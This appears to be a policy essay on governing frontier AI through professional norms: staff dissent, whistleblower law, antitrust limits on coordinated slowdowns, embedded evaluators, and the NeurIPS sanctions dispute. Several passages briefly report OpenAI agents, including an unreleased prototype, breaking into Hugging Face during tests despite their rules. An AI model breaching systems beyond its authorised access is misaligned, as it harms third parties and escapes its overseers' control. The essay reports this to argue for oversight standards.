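Staff probably helped to put slowing down on the agenda. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) takes its title from their statement. But his stated reasons are that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and those might have persuaded him without the staff. There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which staff at a frontier developer stopped a project by jointly refusing to work on it. Employees may have refused privately. Those who resign can no longer object from inside the company.

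Researchers may have more influence when they choose an employer. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. His account is flattering to Anthropic, but it is plausible while companies compete for a small number of skilled people.

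### What whistleblower law protects

Ordinary American whistleblower law protects people who report violations of the law, and building a dangerous AI system may not break any law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a 2024 letter in which thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

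Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that cases like this discourage other employees from speaking up, whether or not the dismissal was retaliatory.

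California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The law mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have no protection. The EU extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act in August 2026. Bills in Congress would protect AI staff across the United States, but none had passed by then.

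Whistleblower laws protect people who report a danger, but not necessarily people who refuse to work on it. American labour law protects employees who act together over their own pay and conditions, but it excludes managers and may not cover a protest about a product's potential harm to the public. A professional body would therefore have to provide much of the protection dissenters need, for instance by paying their legal costs or finding them new jobs.

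### A safety rule that the Supreme Court struck down

Companies face the same dilemma as their engineers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), many of the people building frontier AI thought by July 2026 that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but no company could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. The obvious solution is for them all to slow down together, but in the United States that could violate the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

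Professional associations have used safety to defend agreements that limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule that barred members from bidding against one another on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

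The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Justice John Paul Stevens called it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so judges may ask whether a rule helps or harms competition, but not whether competition itself is bad. The court therefore never had to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous.

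Quinn (1980), an engineer writing in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, stressed that the ruling did not require anyone to bid. Each engineer could still decline to compete on price, and the society lost only its power to forbid others from doing so. The court also left room for associations to adopt a narrower ethics rule against deceptively low bids.

### When members misuse a standard

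ASME ran into a different problem with its boiler code, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 Hydrolevel, a small competitor, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller with a version that included a short time delay.

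A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, an executive at the insurer Hartford, helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay met the code. The chairman then wrote the reply himself, which went out on ASME's stationery and implied that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen shared its contents with customers.

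ASME later told Hydrolevel that the code did not ban delays, but the firm continued to lose business and eventually sold its assets for scrap value. ASME investigated internally and commended the vice-chairman for his forthright conduct. His part in drafting the letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

The court held ASME liable by six votes to three, although the two men had acted to benefit their employers, not the society. They had spoken with ASME's apparent authority, and buyers believed them because of its reputation. The majority reasoned that a society liable only for conduct it had approved would have an incentive to know as little as possible about its volunteers' actions. A body that writes AI safety tests would run the same risk of liability if employees of leading developers sat on its committees and used a test to label a rival's model unsafe.

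### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei's essay appeared, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in California on behalf of a proposed class of paying customers. They claim the rivals illegally agreed to slow progress, which would leave customers with a worse product for their money (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)).

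In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite the July staff statement as a sign that coordination had begun months earlier. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask the government for rules. A court will have to decide whether public replies to an essay amount to an agreement. Even if the suit fails, company lawyers may be warier of letting staff sign joint statements.

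Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption, but his company asked Congress to clarify whether a joint slowdown would be legal (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). Some senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

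AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption met suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, treated it as a ruse.

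In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers on whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators, such as a letter stating in advance whether they would challenge a particular plan. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that shut out competitors. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that regulators could weigh safety against lost competition at all. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the experts, and it published their answers without names or a count, so the answers show the range of opinion better than how common each view is.

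### Which norms are exposed

The risk under competition law depends on what competitors promise one another. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the lawyer Felstead (2026) compares several designs for a pause agreement, starting from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their proposal, developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger.

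If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A binding contract between them to pause could count as a limit on output, which courts usually condemn without considering the reasons for it. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Commitments, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they make it easier to prove that the companies had an agreement.

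The table extends this reasoning to other norms that an association of AI practitioners might promote.

| Norm | Risk under US competition law | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Low | It has agreed nothing with a rival |
| Staff or companies jointly ask for a law | Low | Courts protect joint requests to the government |
| Common format for incident reports | Low | Nobody limits what they build or sell |
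| Shared safety tests | Low to moderate | Members could design a test to exclude a rival |
| A common auditor that can trigger pauses | Moderate to high | One company's result restricts another's product |
| A code that bars members from building certain models | High if it binds competing firms | It resembles the engineers' ban on bidding |
| Rivals agree to stop training or delay releases | High | Courts may treat it as a limit on output |

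Anthropic has since used the safest option. In November Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for others. Miller, a competition lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies may also have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver implies. American regulators are also rewriting their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they last issued in 2000 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026).

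Felstead points out that if Congress required developers to stop at a certain danger level, obeying the law would not be a conspiracy. Practitioners therefore need the state's help more with a joint slowdown than with any other norm, and they are discussing one because states have agreed on so little.

### Work that nobody outside can see

Medical editors could make researchers register their trials because the researchers wanted to publish, but a frontier developer can keep its best work private. Nolan reports that one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype the company never meant to release. The prototype would not have faced peer review or a buyer's request for certification. Hugging Face detected the break-in days before OpenAI connected the break-in with its own tests.

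Amodei proposed in September that every frontier company should let outside evaluators work on its premises with roughly the same access as an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished products. Anthropic committed to this at once. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organisations, including METR, each with a set scope. It can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication.

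Embedded evaluators can see whether a company follows its own rules in daily work, much as American inspectors could check audit firms' work after China let them read the working papers. They may also carry norms between companies, since people from METR who have seen good practice at one developer will expect it at the next. They would have to keep each company's plans secret from its rivals.

Evaluators have much less power than an inspector under ASME's system, who must accept each boiler before the manufacturer can stamp it. Evaluators can report a danger but can't stop a training run, and a company that invited them can restrict their access or ask them to leave. No Chinese developer appears to have made a similar commitment.

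Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors work inside large banks. That precedent is mixed. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades even though a federal regulator had dozens of examiners there. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information and that the regulator had missed warning signs. Bank examiners also have legal powers that AI evaluators lack. Amodei now wants a law requiring embedded evaluators, which would at least prevent companies from sending them away.

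### Credit for mathematics

Mathematicians' norms have little influence on AI companies, even when the companies publish. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for mathematical work to humans. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Disclosure has spread more widely, and by late November about half of new mathematics papers declared some contribution from AI.

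Journals could refuse papers that break the declaration, but this would mostly hurt university mathematicians, who, unlike AI companies, need publications to get jobs and grants. In September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). A company can also convince people that a result is correct without a journal's referees, by writing the proof in a formal language that a computer checks. Safety rules inside a laboratory are harder for outsiders to monitor, because they could fail without anyone outside noticing, whereas anyone can read the author line on a paper.

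### When AI systems do the research

Professions spread norms by training people, who carry what they learn from job to job. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but were now writing most of the leading companies' code. In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern".

If AI systems can do the work of every engineer who refuses, the company can replace all ten, and the two columns in which refusal succeeds disappear from the engineers' dilemma. Refusing is then worth −4 whatever the others do. A strict licensing body could still persuade engineers to refuse, but the company would release the flawed model without them.

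People could keep control of some decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, connect agents to the internet or release a model. If a law required a licensed person to approve each one, the company could not automate the approvals, and a single refusal would have more effect than it does now. The approver would also need enough time and information to judge work done by AI systems, or approval would become a formality.

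Developers can also train rules into their systems. A company can give every copy of a model the same instructions overnight, which no profession can do with its members, but the company also chooses the rules. The models may not follow them, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A professional association cannot discipline a model, but it could write a standard for how research agents must behave, for example that they stop and report when they meet a security barrier. Embedded evaluators could then test each company's agents against that standard.

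## Sanctions and state control: the NeurIPS dispute and its precedents

Employers largely decide what AI practitioners work on and publish, but governments can limit whom a professional body deals with. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS told researchers that US sanctions law required the conference to refuse papers from a range of institutions, which seemed to include some of China's best-known technology companies. Chinese professional bodies called a boycott, and the organisers backed down within the week.

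### From handbook to apology

The NeurIPS Foundation, a non-profit registered in California, released its handbook for the 2026 conference on 23 March. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis, quotes the original text, which described peer review, editing and publishing as "services" that US law forbade the foundation to provide to anyone representing a sanctioned institution. The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions. According to OFAC, the tool searches its strictest blacklist together with several milder lists, including one of Chinese companies with alleged military ties. A search for "Huawei" would have returned a match.

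On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF) asked all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its graded list of recommended venues unless the organisers quickly corrected their mistake. Guangming Daily's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026) printed the demands. The Chinese Association of Automation joined the call, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

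Some researchers outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused on 26 March to review for the conference and called the policy absurd, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

On 27 March CAST, the state-backed federation to which the CCF belongs, stopped paying for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and said that papers accepted there would no longer count as "representative achievements" in applications for its own projects. Hours later the foundation apologised. Baptista reported for Reuters that the foundation blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and limited the ban to the strictest list, the only one it had applied in earlier years.

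### Which list binds a conference

Washington keeps several blacklists with very different effects. Much of the coverage confused them.

| List | Agency | What it restricts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) | Treasury | Almost all dealings with Americans, including services | Alleged terrorists and drug traffickers; many Russian organisations |
| Chinese military-industrial companies | Treasury | Americans' trading in the companies' shares and bonds | Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime |
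| Entity List | Commerce Department | Exports of American technology without a licence | Huawei, Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University |

Only the SDN list generally bars American organisations from providing services to those on it. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) placed Huawei, SenseTime, SMIC and two other Chinese companies on that list, but Huawei is not on it. If the digest had been right, the foundation's apology would have changed nothing for these companies, because the foundation kept the SDN ban.

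Other reports also listed Harbin and Beihang as at risk. Both universities are on the Commerce Department's list, which the Treasury's tool does not search, so even a search through the original link probably would not have found them.

The corrected rule, on NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page, bars anyone on the SDN list and anyone the foundation "reasonably believes" to represent or be affiliated with a listed person or body. Under the rule, the conference will consider submissions from everyone in the "Non-SDN" category. The page also places OFAC in the State Department, a small error that suggests how little expertise in sanctions law a conference can draw on, even after a crisis over sanctions.

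The narrow rule is also open to interpretation. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, no court has decided whether reviewing a paper is a prohibited service. In a 2024 settlement, the Treasury accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference was not a prohibited service, but only under conditions such as no exchange of money. Reviewers do more than provide a platform, because they help authors improve the work. Fines can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars per violation, even an unintended one, so a cautious lawyer will advise a small non-profit to refuse the paper.

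### Earlier clashes between sanctions and professional bodies

IEEE, the electrical engineers' association, faced this problem more than twenty years earlier. In 2003 the Treasury told it that editing papers from embargoed countries such as Iran required a government licence. Publishers and scientists protested, and in 2004 the Treasury reversed the ruling, allowing IEEE to continue reviewing and copyediting work from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. The reversal concerned embargoes on whole countries, so it does not settle how a conference should treat a particular institute on the SDN list.

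In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, and IEEE told its editors not to use the company's employees as reviewers. The CCF suspended cooperation with IEEE's communications society and asked its members to stop submitting papers to it. IEEE lifted the restriction within days. The Star credits strong opposition from Chinese academics, but IEEE acted after the Commerce Department clarified that export controls did not cover peer review. The protest may have led both IEEE and the department to act faster, but it would probably have achieved less if the department had said that the controls did cover peer review.

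Security teams got no such relief that year. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international body whose members warn one another about cyberattacks and software flaws, suspended Huawei in September 2019, citing the same export rules. It suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Because attacks can spread across borders, the remaining members also lost a source of warnings. Any AI incident registry operating under American law could be forced to make similar exclusions.

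Governments can make exceptions when exclusion hurts them. After Huawei's listing, some American companies stayed away from technical standards meetings because they feared that talking to its engineers would count as an export, which left Huawei with more influence there. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed its rules so that American companies could share technology with Huawei to write standards. A similar exception for AI safety tests or incident reports would remove one legal obstacle without relaxing controls on chips.

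Some critics of NeurIPS proposed another remedy, moving the organisation abroad. The foundation behind RISC-V, an open design standard for computer chips, moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 after members worried about American trade restrictions. But American citizens and companies remain subject to US sanctions law wherever an association is based, and NeurIPS would still depend on American reviewers, sponsors and officers.

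Russian researchers have had the least success. Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions* reports, based on a social-media post, that ICLR, another leading AI conference, withdrew a paper it had accepted for a talk. The authors had named a Moscow AI institute that the Treasury added to the SDN list in August 2024. ICLR did not quickly reverse its decision. Russia supplies far fewer papers and reviewers than China, but the ICLR organisers also had much less legal room, so the contrast with NeurIPS does not by itself prove that the number of papers and reviewers decided the outcome.

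### After the apology

CAST did not consider the correction sufficient. The Wire China reported in April that CAST was maintaining its position, and CAST does not appear to have withdrawn either measure since. But the measures were narrower than many reports suggested. CAST's *Statement* (2026) covers one year's conference and disqualifies NeurIPS papers only from applications for CAST's own projects. It also promises to recognise the papers' academic influence if a Chinese national society evaluates them. Universities and China's main funder of basic research could still count the papers as they liked.

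Fear may have had more effect than the rule itself. A former area chair, a senior volunteer who oversees reviewing, told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because it might look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different countries and companies under different constraints. American academics described the same caution. A computer science professor at a public university said that "everyone tends to overreact" to be safe, and that he was very careful in his dealings with colleagues in China even though his research is public.

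The number of Chinese authors who stayed away is still unclear. NeurIPS sent authors its decisions in September, but no count of accepted papers by country seems to have appeared ahead of the conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December. China was ahead of the United States at the 2025 conference, so a sharp fall should be easy to see once someone publishes the figures.

The conference has kept some ties with mainland institutions. Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is one of its 13 invited speakers. He is the first person working at a mainland university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue, according to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). His invitation is better evidence of the organisers' wishes than of how many Chinese researchers submitted papers.

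Other conferences offer only indirect evidence. NetEase's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026) reports that Chinese papers and universities led at ICML, another top machine-learning conference, in July. But ICML collected submissions in January, before the dispute.

IJCAI, a long-established general AI conference, is more informative because the CCF had lowered its grade from A to B. Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60 percent of the total, and 541 were accepted (Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*). Leiphone concluded that people may overestimate how much the CCF's grades influence Chinese authors. However, IJCAI's deadline also fell in January, around when the argument over the grade seems to have begun, so some authors may have submitted before they knew about the downgrade.

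Chinese conferences have gained official attention, but not yet measurable prestige. CAST redirected its NeurIPS travel money to them and to foreign conferences that, in its words, respect the rights of Chinese scholars. In the two weeks after the dispute, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how they could become more competitive, according to a scientist involved in one of the conferences. No submission figures yet show that authors have moved. A new conference has to persuade employers and researchers in other countries that its reviewing is as selective as that of NeurIPS, and money alone cannot do that quickly.

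### How the Party supervises Chinese societies

Chinese professional societies are under state supervision from their founding. Under State Council regulations dating from 1998, a society normally needs a supervising body that takes responsibility for its work before it can register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs or a local civil affairs office. It files annual reports and can lose its registration. Reforms since 2013 have let some scientific groups register without a supervisor, but the large national societies still have one.

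Officials can also refuse to register a society if another with similar aims already exists in the area. Members who dislike their society's leaders therefore cannot easily do what dissatisfied South African doctors did in 1982 and start a rival. Since 2018 the ministry has required societies to include Party-building in their charters, meaning the work of organising and strengthening the Communist Party within each society.

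CAST supervises around 200 national societies, including the CCF. Its charter places it under the Party's leadership and describes it as a bridge between the Party and the country's scientists. A Party leadership group inside CAST makes its main decisions. The Party leadership can therefore reach researchers through the same federation that vouches for Chinese engineering degrees in the Washington Accord.

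The CCF is more independent than this structure implies. Its members choose their leaders in contested elections, and it called for the boycott two days before CAST announced anything. Computer scientists had an obvious reason to be angry, and they had reacted the same way to IEEE in 2019. Officials may have encouraged the CCF privately, but nothing published shows that they ordered the boycott.

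The CCF cannot easily use a boycott against its own government. A boycott of an American foundation suited Beijing. Wang Fei-Yue, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, praised the protest in *王飞跃:中国学术界的这次集体发声意义深远* as a defence of China's academic sovereignty. No Chinese society appears to have called a comparable boycott of the domestic companies that supply surveillance systems to the police in Xinjiang, although the companies' researchers publish at the same conferences.

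### Visas, prosecutions and access to models

American officials have no equivalent of CAST's leadership group inside NeurIPS, and nothing suggests that they asked NeurIPS to tighten its rules. The foundation acted on its own, adopting stricter rules than the law required because it misjudged the law. The US government can influence practitioners more directly, for example by controlling who may enter the country.

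A 2020 presidential proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers whom the government linked to China's military. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to catch economic spies but mainly pursued scholars of Chinese heritage, according to The Wire China. In the professor's experience, these pressures have made it very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

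Such pressures may help explain why more Chinese AI researchers now stay in China, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States was still good at keeping those it already had.

European visa refusals can have a similar effect. China had 669 registered participants at IJCAI in Bremen, Germany, in August, more than any other country, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese attendees. A vice-chair of the programme committee told the reporter that strict officials at the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused many applications. China also restricts travel. According to Reuters, in March it barred two executives of Manus, an AI agent company, from leaving the country while regulators examined the company's sale to Meta.

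Marina Zhang, of the University of Technology Sydney, analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019. The share of papers written jointly by researchers in the two countries has fallen, and she sees two separate networks forming, one around each country. The share could fall even if the number of joint papers held steady, because Chinese researchers now publish so much more among themselves. Authors based in China led about 40 percent of the articles that ACM, the computing society, published in 2025, twice the 2020 figure. Still, a drop in joint work weakens one of the main ways practitioners learn each other's habits.

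The Trump administration has also restricted cooperation on safety testing with an ally. Until 11 October 2026, it blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. The institute is a government body, and several American developers had worked with it willingly. An independent association with Chinese members could expect more suspicion, and it would have no government to argue on its behalf.

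### Instruments of the state, or powers of their own?

On one reading of these cases, associations do what their governments want. IEEE, FIRST and NeurIPS all excluded people because of American law, and IEEE could restore normal reviewing only after an agency told it that the law allowed this. In China, CAST followed a policy that suited the Party. If this reading is right, associations can carry a safety norm across borders only as far as both governments permit.

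The boycott also supports a different reading, that conference organisers depend on the labour of their professional community. NeurIPS 2025 relied on more than 20,000 reviewers and 1,600 area chairs, nearly all of them unpaid, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. The conference can run with fewer submissions, but it needs reviewers to judge them. Chinese companies matter commercially too. ByteDance was a top-tier sponsor in 2025, KrASIA reported, and Huawei had sponsored earlier conferences. Yet no one from a mainland institution sat on the foundation's board that year, so Chinese researchers had few ways to influence its rules other than withdrawing their labour.

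The foundation says it was correcting an error, and it might have done so without the boycott once its lawyers looked again. It thanked the community for "bringing this issue to our attention", which at least acknowledges that the protest prompted the review. Four days is also very fast for such a body. But the protesters reversed only restrictions that the law had never required. The SDN ban remained, as did American jurisdiction over the conference, which was the deeper complaint in China. A professional boycott seems able to stop an association from going beyond its government's requirements, but there is no sign here that it can get those requirements loosened.

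The protesters used this power in a dispute over access to publication, and mobilising researchers for safety would be harder. A Huawei researcher shut out of NeurIPS loses something immediately, colleagues can see the loss, and hardly anyone in the field thinks the exclusion is fair. Researchers who stopped work on a dangerous model would bear the loss themselves, for a benefit that many of them doubt. NeurIPS can already reject papers under its ethics rules, and no association has threatened to withdraw its reviewers because the organisers apply those rules too leniently.

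A safety campaign could use this method on a modest scale. The CCF and its American counterparts could each decline to review for conferences that publish papers on dangerous capabilities without requiring them to describe how the researchers contained their models. Authors could comply easily, reviewers could check the description, and neither government would have to change a law. The societies could also act without a joint agreement, which would avoid some legal trouble. The rule would not affect companies that don't publish, and CAST would have to accept that it might keep out some Chinese papers.
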